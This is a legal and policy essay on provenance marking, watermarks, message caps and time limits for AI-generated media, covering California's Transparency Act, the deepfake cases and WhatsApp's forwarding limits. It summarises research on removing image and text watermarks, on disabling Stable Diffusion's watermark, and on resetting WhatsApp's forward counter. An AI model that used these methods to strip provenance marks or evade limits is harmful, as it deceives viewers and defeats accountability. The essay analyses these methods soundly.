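A statistical watermark is a pattern that software can detect but people normally can't notice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described one for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Someone with the key can later rebuild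 the lists and count how many tokens are green. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green each time, and a passage of T tokens contains g green ones, the detector computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary 200-token passage contains about 100 green tokens. A passage with 140 green tokens has a z-score of about 5.7, which would occur by chance roughly once in 100 million passages.

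The detector counts tokens without interpreting them. But the method needs some freedom in word choice, so it works poorly on short answers and on text with only one correct wording, such as a quotation. Paraphrasing also weakens the watermark. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, tested watermarked text that people had thoroughly rewritten. The detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognize it, with the false-alarm rate set at one in 100,000.

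Image watermarks hide a pattern in tiny changes to many pixels, or in the random noise the generator starts from. Many survive ordinary compression, but a determined attacker can often remove them. Zhao and colleagues, in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), added noise to watermarked pictures and had a generative model reconstruct them. This removed 93 to 99 percent of the marks made with the RivaGAN scheme, while simpler attacks removed at most 3 percent. Zhao and colleagues thought marks built into a picture's overall structure might hold up better. Kassis and Hengartner's *UnMarker* (2025) attacked those as well, without using the detector, and reduced the best detection rate to 43 percent.

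Signed metadata is a record stored in the file alongside the picture. The leading standard, C2PA, comes from a coalition of technology and media companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The generator records what made the file and when. It adds a hash, a short string that changes if the picture changes, and signs the record with a private key. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature against the signer's public certificate to tell whether anyone has altered the picture since. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed entry to the file's history.

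This record is hard to forge but easy to lose. A screenshot copies the pixels without the metadata, and some websites discard metadata when they compress uploads. Some companies now add a watermark that points to a stored copy of the signed record. A valid signature also proves only that a certain key signed the record. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its camera certificates after a photographer showed that one model would sign a picture containing an image it had not captured.

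### A trigger that depends on the tool

California's AI Transparency Act is a nearly pure example of a neutral marking rule. It took effect on August 2, 2026, and the legislature rewrote it eight weeks later through SB 1000. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California must now embed a hidden mark in the images, video and audio the system creates or alters, as far as technically feasible. The mark gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free tool that reads their marks. The original Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users and required providers to give users the option of a visible label. SB 1000 dropped both the threshold and the label requirement.

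The Act does not cover text. Violations cost $5,000 each, and every day counts as a separate violation, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains. From January 1, 2027, under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), large online platforms will also have to detect standard provenance data, show users whether it identifies content as AI-generated, and avoid knowingly removing it. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must let users include similar marks in what they capture. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also announced a ban on deleting digital watermarks.

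The argument that such a duty is neutral is that a generator has to mark a campaign video and a birthday card in the same way. Under *City of Austin*, having to open the file to check for the mark should not change that, and software can check without anyone deciding what the picture means. SB 1000 takes the same approach in its exceptions for minor changes, such as cropping and adjusting color. A crop can be deceptive if it removes the person holding the gun, but the law treats all crops alike, so no official has to decide which ones mislead.

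The Act's exemption for services that provide exclusively video games without user-generated content is less clearly content-neutral. It distinguishes between media, not topics, but a challenger could compare it to the exemptions for news, sports and entertainment that made Virginia's one-hour limit content-based. The legislature reduced this risk by narrowing the exemption, which originally also covered television, streaming, movies and other interactive experiences.

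The law's purpose is easier to challenge. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the Act, says "The goal isn't to tell people what to believe," but the announcement also presents the Act as a response to election deepfakes and scams. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1000* (2026), begins with deepfake pornography, scams and political disinformation. A challenger would cite these passages to show that California is worried about what the media show. The state would do better to argue that it is useful to know where a picture came from, whatever it shows. An insurer assessing a photo of a damaged car wants to know whether a camera took it, and a newspaper's picture editor wants to know the same about a news photo.

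### Compelled speech and anonymity

A marking rule with a neutral purpose would still face the objection that it compels speech. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* argues that government compels speech even when it requires "just metadata." The bills it criticizes include a Washington proposal for hidden marks much like California's. FIRE thinks such bills can't be defended under the more lenient test for commercial disclosures, because that test applies to speech that proposes a transaction, and AI-made media include art and political commentary. FIRE also argues that the bills are too broad, because a duty to mark nearly all AI media isn't tailored to any specific problem.

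A state could tailor its rule more closely by requiring marks only on deceptive media, but then an official would have to decide what is deceptive, and the rule would become content-based. California can argue that a broad rule fits its purpose because the interest in knowing where media come from extends to all AI media. That argument works only if the court accepts this interest as important in itself.

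FIRE's objection is strongest against a visible label on someone's own work, because the label may lead viewers to distrust the work before they have looked at it. A hidden record of which product made a file is more like a serial number, and the Ninth Circuit's recent decisions give California a fair chance of defending it as a factual disclosure about a company's own product. But the record stays in the picture when the user publishes it, and if the picture is political satire, the user's speech is not commercial.

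FIRE also predicts that marking could make some deception easier, since people may mistake an unmarked fake for a real picture. Becker partly agrees, warning in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis that visible labels imply that unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. SB 1000 drops the visible-label option, but the problem may return in January, when platforms must start showing users what the hidden marks contain.

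Anonymous speakers have a separate claim. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court reviewed a $100 fine against Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out leaflets opposing a school tax. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers," and Ohio required election leaflets to name the person responsible. The Court held that choosing to remain anonymous is part of the freedom of speech, like other choices about what a text includes. It also noted that Ohio's law was content-based because it covered only documents designed to influence voters. The law would probably have failed even if it had covered leaflets on every subject, because in *Talley v. California* (1960) the Court had struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required handbills on any subject to carry names and addresses.

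A mark that names the software reveals much less than a leaflet that names its author. California's mark doesn't have to identify the user, and SB 1000 generally bars the verification tools from revealing personal information without the person's consent. The remaining danger is the unique identifier. If a provider logs which account each identifier belongs to, a prosecutor with a subpoena might be able to trace an anonymous satirist. A legislature could prevent this by banning such logs.

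### California's election deepfake laws

In 2024 California also passed two laws that applied only to media on political subjects. One, AB 2839, barred people from knowingly distributing deceptive, digitally altered media about candidates and elections in the months around a vote. It let satirists post such media if they labeled it as manipulated. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr. Reagan," sued, as did the satirical website The Babylon Bee. Kohls had made a parody campaign advertisement that used an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to call her a "diversity hire."

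In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the state defended AB 2839 as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, and argued it satisfied strict scrutiny. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suspended most of the law in October 2024. He was concerned partly about the required label, which had to be as large as the largest other text in a video and would have filled Kohls's whole screen. In August 2025 he ruled for the challengers, and Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) quotes his finding that the law "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker." The viewpoint problem was that the law's definition of forbidden media covered fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances but not fakes that flattered the candidate. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because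 They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) reports that Mendez considered election integrity a compelling interest but did not think the law was the least restrictive way to protect it.

The other law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms block deceptive media about candidates. Mendez struck it down too, but according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* he relied on Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* notes that he declined to decide the free-speech arguments. His ruling therefore sets no precedent on content neutrality, but it shows that a state duty on platforms can conflict with federal law regardless of what triggers the duty.

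California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where FIRE and TechFreedom's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported the challengers. By September 1, 2026, the state legislature had also approved one bill to modify an existing ban on deceptively altered election media and another to extend such a ban until 2031, according to the Assembly Elections Committee's *Elections-Related Measures Approved by the Legislature in 2026* (2026).

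Under the Transparency Act, by contrast, the company whose software imitated Harris's voice would have to embed a hidden mark, and Kohls could publish the joke without an on-screen label. Nobody would have to decide whether the video was deceptive or bad for Harris. Because the Act doesn't judge content, it would also offer Harris no remedy if a malicious fake with the same mark convinced voters a day before the election.

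### Marking rules in Europe and China

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act contains both a tool-based duty and subject-based duties. The tool-based duty, in Article 50(2), requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this duty has applied since August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market before then had until December 2 to comply. Like California's hidden mark, it applies whatever the output shows, but it also covers text.

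Article 50(4) requires users of the systems to label deepfakes and text published "on matters of public interest," in the words of the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An American court would probably call the text rule content-based, since someone has to decide which subjects are of public interest. The definition of a deepfake also depends partly on what an image shows, because the image must resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. European courts can uphold such distinctions if they are proportionate.

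The Commission published a voluntary code of practice for these duties on June 10, 2026. Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Senator Josh Becker quotes the chairs of the group that worked on marking as saying that California's Act had helped them define their rules and that the two were aligned. A company may be able to build one marking system for both the EU and California, though SB 1000 came after the code.

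China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 1, 2025, require more. Providers must add visible or audible labels to many kinds of output, including text, and put a hidden label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a reference number. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users that a post is AI-generated if they find it. If they don't find it, they mark the post as possibly AI-generated when the uploader says that AI made it, and as suspected when they only detect signs of AI. These triggers are about as neutral as California's. But China also requires users of such services to register under their real identities, so officials could use a reference number to trace a post to a person. Under *McIntyre*, an American state could not require labels that make people so easy to identify.

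### Whether the marks reach viewers and change their minds

A mark can help viewers only if it survives the upload and the platform shows it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight large social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. That month the publication Indicator reported the results of a larger test, with 516 AI-made images and videos posted on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled about 30 percent of them. These results suggest that a duty on generators alone accomplishes little. Both tests came before most of the legal duties described here, and repeating them after January 2027 would show whether California's platform rule makes a difference.

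Even a label that viewers see and believe may not change what they think. In the earlier experiment on political messages, Gallegos and colleagues found that the AI-written arguments moved support for a policy by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) compared with no label, which is how human-written content would usually appear under a marking law. The labels also had no significant effect on whether people thought the message was accurate or intended to share it.

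The experiment does not rule out larger effects in other settings. It used little-known policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and its AI label described the AI as an expert, which no marking law requires. Older participants reacted somewhat more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. The experiment also did not test images or video, where learning that an event never happened could matter much more than learning who wrote an argument. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes another experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI rather than a human. But people can rate an argument poorly and still change their opinion because of it, and Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in opinion directly.

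These results give a state more support for defending its law as a way to inform people where a message came from than as a way to protect voters from persuasion. In the experiment, 94.6 percent of the participants who saw the AI label believed it. But the label had little effect on persuasion, and a challenger can cite that as evidence that labels don't protect voters. The small effect also suggests that a label reduces speakers' influence less than FIRE fears.

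### Labels joined to recommendations

Some platforms use information about a file's origin to decide how widely to distribute it. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the music streaming service Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Deezer identifies these tracks with its own detection software, so it doesn't rely on uploaders to disclose them or on generators to mark them. It labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. They account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent, typically because automated accounts played the tracks to collect royalties.

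The policy may not explain the low share of listening, since most new tracks by unknown artists attract few listeners anyway, and Deezer's figures don't show what would have happened if it had recommended these. Removing tracks from recommendations also does little against fraud, because an automated account can play a track without anyone recommending it. The policy's more plausible benefit is that human musicians don't have to compete for recommendations with tens of thousands of machine-made tracks a day.

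Deezer can adopt this policy because it is a private company. If a state ordered every music service to do the same, it could argue that the rule applies regardless of what a song says, since it would cover AI-made love songs and protest songs alike. But the order would also override the services' choices about what to recommend, which *Moody* protects at least when they reflect a service's own standards. The state would need evidence of the harm and of how much the order would reduce it.

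### Harms that marks don't reach

A file can be accurately marked as AI-made and still do terrible harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts how fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school in 2024. An accurate label saying that AI made the images would have done little for the students. The committee also describes a company that lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake. A hidden mark in a media file does not help someone on a live call who has no reason to check for it. Fraud law and laws against nonconsensual sexual images deal with these harms more directly, but they have to consider what the media show.

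Models that people can download and run themselves leave another gap. California has tried to narrow it by regulating the sites that distribute them, which the National Law Review describes as websites or applications that offer a system's source code or model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). From January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer systems that fail to embed the required marks. But anyone who has downloaded a system can change it. Users of the original release of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, could turn off its watermark by deleting one line of code. SB 1000 requires a provider to act only when it knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marks, and it doesn't require providers to look for such licensees. Someone who alters a copy at home is unlikely to be identified. Watermarks built into the weights would be harder to remove,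 but a forger could still use an older model that has none.

People also deceive each other without AI. In 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, spread widely after someone slowed it down to make her speech sound slurred. The edit required only ordinary software, so a rule triggered by generative AI would not have covered it. When cameras begin adding provenance marks in 2028, a real photograph of one war could carry a valid signature and still be captioned as a photograph of another.

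## Can the law cap how much an AI system sends or produces?

A throughput cap limits how many outputs, messages or actions a person or system may produce or send in a given time, such as an hourly limit on chatbot messages. It directly addresses crowding, which provenance marks don't prevent. Someone with thousands of automated accounts could truthfully label every post as AI-made and still crowd other people out of a forum.

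The effort of writing used to limit many of these floods. Zvi points out in *Levels of Friction* that employers and courts relied on how tedious it was to apply for a job or file a lawsuit. AI removes much of that tedium. He writes that AI-assisted applications have so flooded public portals for software jobs that applying through them gets people nowhere. He often proposes adding a new obstacle where the old one has gone, and he prefers charges to wasted time because the money at least goes to someone. A cap is cruder than a charge, but it doesn't favor people who can afford to pay.

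### Where to count, and how

A legislature could apply a cap to the company that provides the model, the platform that carries the messages, or the person or office that receives them. A model provider can count how much text a customer generates and how many actions an AI agent takes as it carries out tasks on websites and in other software. But the provider often can't tell what happens to the text afterward and has no control over a model that someone has downloaded. A platform can count everything an account posts, whatever software wrote it, but only on its own service. A recipient such as a grant agency can count what arrives from each applicant and refuse anything over the cap. This works regardless of the model or platform, as long as the recipient knows who the applicants are.

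The software that enforces a cap is a rate limiter, and a common design is the token bucket. The tokens here are permits to send, not the pieces of words that a language model produces. Suppose a bucket holds at most ten tokens and gains one every minute. Each message uses up a token, and when the bucket is empty the sender has to wait. Someone who has been silent for a while can therefore send ten messages at once and then one a minute. If a full bucket holds b tokens and gains r tokens a minute, the most that anyone can send in t minutes is

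b + rt.

In this example, the bucket allows 10 + 60 = 70 messages in the first hour, which would break a legal cap of sixty messages an hour even though the bucket refills at exactly that rate. The operator could comply by adding only fifty tokens an hour. Counting messages by clock hour is simpler but allows a larger excess, because a user could send sixty messages at 12:59 and sixty more at 1:00. A statute should therefore say "in any period of sixty minutes."

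The law should also define what counts as one message. A post to a group of 1,000 people could count once or 1,000 times. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, counts people when it limits how many messages businesses send there. Under Meta's *Messaging Limits*, updated in May 2026, a new business can message at most 250 different users in any 24 hours, outside customer service conversations. The limit can rise to 2,000, then 10,000, then 100,000, and eventually disappear. To reach 2,000, a business can verify its identity or build up a record of messages that Meta rates as high quality, and the later increases also depend on quality. A state could copy the numbers and the verification, but it should leave out the quality rating, because somebody would have to judge the messages or count complaints about them, and unpopular opinions attract complaints.

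### Decibels and dollars

The legal argument for a cap starts with *Kovacs v. Cooper*, a case about sound trucks. Automated sending, like a loudspeaker, lets one person reach many people with little extra effort, including people who never asked to hear the message. A numerical cap limits volume for every sender, and officials can apply it without reading any messages. A sender who reaches the cap can still write to people by hand, publish a website or buy an advertisement. On this view, courts should apply intermediate scrutiny, and a state should win if it has good evidence of flooding by automated messages and sets a reasonable cap.

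The Supreme Court rejected a very similar comparison in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had limited how much candidates could spend on their campaigns and barred most other people and groups from spending more than $1,000 a year "relative to a clearly identified candidate." Some of the law's defenders argued that if a city could regulate a sound truck's decibels, Congress could regulate the volume of dollars in politics. The Court called this "a fundamental misconception." Trenton's ordinance limited how people operated sound trucks, but not how much they used them. The spending limits were "direct quantity restrictions" on political communication, which the Court compared in a footnote to letting a motorist drive anywhere, but on a single tank of gasoline. A campaign with less money discusses fewer issues in less depth and reaches a smaller audience.

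The Court struck down the spending limits. It upheld limits on contributions to candidates, reasoning that a donation expresses general support and that a larger donation adds little to the message.

*Buckley* is a serious obstacle for throughput caps because the Court denied the law the more lenient test even though it acknowledged that the law did not focus on the ideas people expressed. The Court also struck down the spending ceilings even though some of them would have affected few campaigns. Only 22 of the 810 major-party candidates for the House in 1974 had spent more than a roughly comparable limit, although 17 of 65 Senate candidates had exceeded theirs.

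*Buckley* probably doesn't rule out a cap on automated sending if the cap leaves enough other ways to reach people. The $1,000 spending ceiling in that case applied to almost every effective means of reaching the public. A full-page advertisement in one city's newspaper cost $6,971.04, nearly seven times what the ceiling let an ordinary citizen spend in a year. A message cap would still let that citizen buy the advertisement. This distinction will weaken if people come to depend on AI for most of their communication. The Court said in 1976 that television, radio and other expensive media had become indispensable to political speech, and a small campaign without staff might now say the same of automated messages.

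The spending limits also applied only to elections, whereas a general cap would treat campaign messages and restaurant promotions alike. Congress had acted partly to equalize people's influence on elections, and the Court held that this interest arose from a belief that the communication itself was harmful. A state would repeat Congress's mistake if it defended a cap as a way to stop groups with better AI from drowning out other people's opinions. It would do better to argue that people need usable inboxes and that public offices need time to read what they receive.

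Some caps fit these arguments better than others. *Buckley* treated the size of an audience as part of the quantity of speech, so a limit on how many people a sender may contact closely resembles the spending limits. A limit on how many automated messages a sender may direct at the same person is easier to defend, because repeat messages don't enlarge the audience. The federal limit on recorded non-commercial messages to home landlines works this way. A cap could also count only unanswered messages. According to The Express Tribune's *WhatsApp to limit unanswered messages in spam crackdown* (2025), WhatsApp was testing a monthly limit on messages to people who haven't replied, though it had not disclosed the number.

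A cap on production would be the hardest to defend. A state that barred chatbots from writing more than 100 pages a day for one user would restrict writing that might never bother anyone, including a novelist's drafts. A limit on how much paper a printing company may buy would raise the same objection. A cap on how many concert tickets an agent may buy, or how many restaurant tables it may reserve, mostly regulates conduct, so it should raise few First Amendment problems.

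### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

The best evidence on how caps work comes from WhatsApp, a private company that the First Amendment doesn't bind. Early in 2018, false rumors about kidnappers spread through India on the app. Gordon-Tapiero, Ohm and Ramaswami (2023), in *Fact and Friction*, report that at least 24 people died in mob attacks tied to such rumors in the first half of that year. In July the Indian government told WhatsApp to take responsibility. The company, which had once let users send a message to as many as 256 chats at once, limited forwarding to five chats at a time in India and twenty elsewhere. It extended the limit of five to the whole world in January 2019, according to a later update to its *More changes to forwarding* (2018). In April 2020, WhatsApp (2020) announced that users could forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many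 times.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues worked out the app's forwarding rules by sending test messages between their own accounts. The person who writes a message faces no forwarding limit and can send it to one group after another, each with up to 1,024 people. Someone who receives it directly can forward it to five chats at once, which can reach 5,120 people if all five are full groups. The next person can also choose five chats, but only one may be a group, so the maximum falls to 1,028 people. After five forwards, the app labels the message "Forwarded many times" and allows only one chat at a time, which lowers the maximum to 1,024. For a user who picks a large group, this strictest limit reduces the audience of a single forward by only four people. Anyone can also immediately forward the same message again to different chats.

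WhatsApp said that its earlier limits reduced total forwarding by 25 percent worldwide. For the one-chat limit, The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020) reported the company's statement that highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70 percent about two weeks after the change. These are large drops, but they don't show how much less people saw of any rumor. Only the sender and recipient can read WhatsApp's encrypted messages, so the company can't tell whether the missing forwards were rumors or other messages, such as prayers. It had also noticed a surge in forwarding early in the pandemic, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. And because copying a message into a new one resets its count, users who responded to the limit by copying would reduce the number of highly forwarded messages even if the content reached just as many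 people.

A simulation offers some evidence on how rumors spread under a cap. Before the one-chat limit existed, de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues collected messages from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around election time for *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019). The Indian data covered 5,839 groups and 362,739 users. They linked any two groups that shared a member and modeled a rumor as an infection. One randomly chosen user passes it to a limited number of groups. Everyone in those groups sees it, and each of them has some probability of passing it on.

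The team compared limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups. Lower limits slowed the spread roughly tenfold, and their conclusion puts the delay at up to a hundredfold compared with the original limit of 256. But a highly contagious rumor still reached nearly everyone. When they added realistic delays between posts, a rumor in one version of the model reached 60 percent of the Indian users within 200 minutes, even with the limit of five.

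A delay can still help, because about 80 percent of the images the team tracked disappeared within two days, so a slower rumor might die out before it reached many people. MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020) described the purpose as giving the truth a chance to catch up. But the simulation probably overstates how well the limit of five worked, because a simulated user could pass a rumor to only five groups in total, while a real user could choose five chats and then five more. The data also came only from public groups, and most conversations on WhatsApp are private.

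Determined users have easier ways around the limits than forwarding repeatedly. WhatsApp attaches a number to each message that records how many times people have forwarded it. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues found that in WhatsApp's browser version they could pause the program and set this number to zero, which removed the "Forwarded many times" label. With another short command they raised the limit from one chat to ten, and the app's error message changed to match. A third method removed every forwarding limit until they closed the browser tab. They did not test these methods on the phone apps.

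Other people had already found the weakness. A search of public code on GitHub returned more than 100 results that set the count to zero, mostly in what appeared to be bots for forwarding messages. Developers had copied one bot template more than 1,200 times, though many copies may never have become working programs. Some unofficial apps ignored the count. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suspect that WhatsApp can't prevent this because the count travels inside the encrypted message. *Don't Break the Chain*, a study of about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil, found that the count often fails in practice. When WhatsApp had flagged a piece of media as forwarded many times, 59 percent of the duplicates lacked the flag.

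Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues conclude that limits like these can slow ordinary people who pass on rumors without thinking, but probably not organized campaigns. That seems right, and it is a problem for an AI rule because an automated sender is much more likely to belong to an organized campaign. A better cap would count everything an account sends, including copies. The platform can keep that count on its own computers, where users can't change it, without reading the messages.

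The researchers recommend forwarding limits to governments as a content-neutral way to fight false news. The limits apply whatever a message says, but their purpose depends on content, as it does in Frischmann and Benesch's case for friction. The researchers also suggest stricter limits before elections, which would give a court reason to conclude that the state was targeting political messages. WhatsApp's stated reason, that users found so much forwarding overwhelming, would suit a state better.

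### Grant applications and self-published books

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, caps applications when it receives them. NIH (2025) reported that AI tools had enabled scientists to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Since September 25, 2025, it has accepted no more than six a year from any principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. Applications for training grants and conferences don't count toward the limit. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* explains that NIH counts each application in the year its advisory council is due to review it, not the year the scientist submits it.

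The same notice contains a second rule, under which NIH will not treat an application "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original idea. To apply this rule, NIH has to work out how someone wrote the text. It relies on detection software, and a mistake could lead to a misconduct investigation of an innocent scientist. The cap only requires NIH to count the applications that name each investigator. It is less precise, because it allows six careless machine-written applications and blocks a seventh even if a scientist spent months on it. But NIH said that relatively few investigators submitted more than six a year, so the cap should block few careful applications. NIH published these figures before the cap took effect, so they don't measure its results.

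NIH's cap is a weak precedent for limits on messages between private people. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional right to make the government listen to them. An agency therefore has much more freedom to limit what it reads than a state has to limit what citizens send each other. Courts, patent offices and agencies that invite public comments could rely on the same principle, but caps there would need more care because people have separate rights to go to court and to petition the government.

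Amazon adopted a much looser cap in September 2023, when its self-publishing service limited each account to three new books a day, which still allows 1,095 a year. The cap should affect almost no human author, but a business that sells machine-written books can do well under it. To tell whether the cap helped, Amazon would have to compare the number of such books before and after the change and check whether publishers had opened more accounts.

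The two caps differ most in how easy it is to get around them by opening another account. An online publisher may be able to open one in an afternoon. NIH's limit applies to a named scientist with a career and usually an institution that submits the application. A laboratory might put a colleague's name on its seventh application, but that uses up one of the colleague's six.

### The price of another account

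The effect of extra accounts is easy to calculate. If someone wants to send M messages a day and a platform allows q messages per account, the sender needs M/q accounts. At c dollars each, the accounts cost

cM/q dollars.

A sender needs 20,000 accounts to send 1,000,000 messages a day under a cap of 50 per account. Those accounts cost $2,000 at ten cents each and $200,000 at ten dollars each. The same cap would deter many organized senders at the higher price but hardly any at the lower one.

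The cost per message also depends on how long the accounts last. If the sender can use each one for d days, the cost is c/(qd). With ten-dollar accounts, each message costs 20 cents if the platform closes the accounts after a day, and about two-thirds of a cent if they last thirty days. A platform that finds and closes fake accounts quickly can therefore make a cap much more effective without lowering it.

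Lowering the cap from 50 to 5 would raise the sender's costs tenfold, and so would raising the price of an account from one dollar to ten. But the lower cap would also stop a chess club's secretary from writing to 40 members, while the higher price would add a one-time cost of nine dollars. For most honest users, expensive accounts with a generous cap are therefore better than cheap accounts with a strict one. Meta has moved in this direction with businesses. Its *Upcoming changes to messaging limits* explains that each phone number had its own limit until October 2025, when all of a business's numbers began to share one. A business can no longer increase its total by adding numbers. It would have to set up another business account, which would start at 250 recipients a day.

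A legislature can't make accounts as hard to obtain as it likes. The most obvious method is to require proof of identity, but *McIntyre* protects anonymous speech, which a law requiring identification for every account would threaten. A law could instead let unverified accounts send a modest number of automated messages and let verified accounts send more. An anonymous critic could then still post, though not to millions of people at once. Challengers would object that this gives anonymous speakers a smaller audience, and *Buckley* would support that objection. A refundable deposit would avoid identification if people could pay it anonymously, but it would burden poor users more. Senders can also hijack or rent other people's accounts, and then what matters is how much those accounts cost.

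### One message may be enough

A cap has almost no effect on harms that need only one output, because any cap that leaves a system usable will allow the first one. A criminal who imitates a grandson's voice to ask for bail money may need only one call. A student can humiliate a classmate with one fake nude image, and someone planning a poisoning may need only one set of instructions.

Slow, targeted persuasion also fits under most caps. At fifty messages a day, one account can send a lonely person 1,500 messages in a month, enough for a close and manipulative relationship. The same account could instead write once to each of 5,000 voters in a local election over 100 days, and its daily total would look like the chess club's. AI makes such campaigns easier because it can tailor each message to the reader, which a cap doesn't prevent. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, reading a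 single AI-written argument shifted people's support for a policy.

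## Can the law limit how long and in what way people use an AI system?

An interaction limit restricts how long, how often, at what hours or through which design features a person uses an AI system. Some legislatures have turned to these limits from caps on the number of messages, because a manipulative relationship can develop even under a cap of fifty messages a day. The closest American court cases concern social media, where states have tried to limit minors' use and the platforms have sued, often through their trade group NetChoice.

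### One hour a day in Virginia and California

SB 854, Virginia's one-hour daily limit on social media for users under sixteen, took effect on January 1, 2026. On February 27, Judge Patricia Giles of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia suspended the law, mainly because its exemptions for news, sports and other subjects made it content-based.

Giles also objected that the law exempted material a service had selected itself but limited material that users had posted. Virginia had explained that binge-watching *Bluey*, a children's cartoon, was less worrying than "doomscrolling on Instagram." She took this to mean that the law favored one kind of speaker, and that this reflected a preference about content. A legislature can delete the list of subjects, but this objection is harder to draft around. Almost any interaction limit will distinguish a service that responds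 to its user from one that shows everyone the same film. A state would have to defend that distinction as based on how the material reaches people, as Congress did in the cable television case.

NetChoice conceded that Virginia had an interest in protecting children, so the dispute under strict scrutiny was about whether the law was narrowly tailored. Virginia relied on a hypothetical law from the Supreme Court's video game case that would make concert promoters turn away minors whose parents had forbidden them to attend. Giles replied that parents set the prohibition in that example, whereas Virginia set the limit itself and left parents to lift it. The limit would stop a child from watching a long church service on YouTube but not an equally long religious program on a streaming service. Adults would also have to show that they were not minors. When Virginia said that parents weren't using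 the controls they already had, Giles suggested that the state could advertise them.

She added that the law would probably fail intermediate scrutiny too, because it burdened so much protected speech and because it exempted interactive games, even though the World Health Organization recognizes a gaming disorder. This part of the opinion is brief and less convincing. She largely reused her findings from strict scrutiny and didn't ask whether Virginia would protect children less effectively without the limit, which is what *Ward* requires. Under *TikTok*, a government may also address one part of a problem at a time. But the exemption for games makes it harder to believe that Virginia was worried about compulsive use in general.

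Virginia appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, and its attorney general argued that social media is "addictive and harmful to children" (MediaPost, *Virginia Renews Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*, 2026). On August 24, a divided court refused to let the state enforce the law during the appeal (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*, 2026). The judges heard argument in late October. Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits* reports that one of them found a "big brother atmosphere" in the law and seemed inclined to keep the injunction. That is only one judge's reaction, and the injunction stays in place until the court rules.

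California's SB 976 also sets a default limit of one hour a day for minors, but the limit applies only to personalized feeds, meaning streams of other users' posts that the service selects using information about the viewer. A minor whose hour is up can still search for videos, request a particular creator's posts and exchange private messages. A service needs a parent's consent before it gives a known minor a personalized feed.

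NetChoice's facial challenge to these provisions failed in 2025 because their constitutionality depended on how each company's algorithm worked. Meta, TikTok and Google then challenged the provisions as applied to them, giving details about their own systems. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bonta* (2026), Judge Edward Davila of the Northern District of California refused to suspend the provisions.

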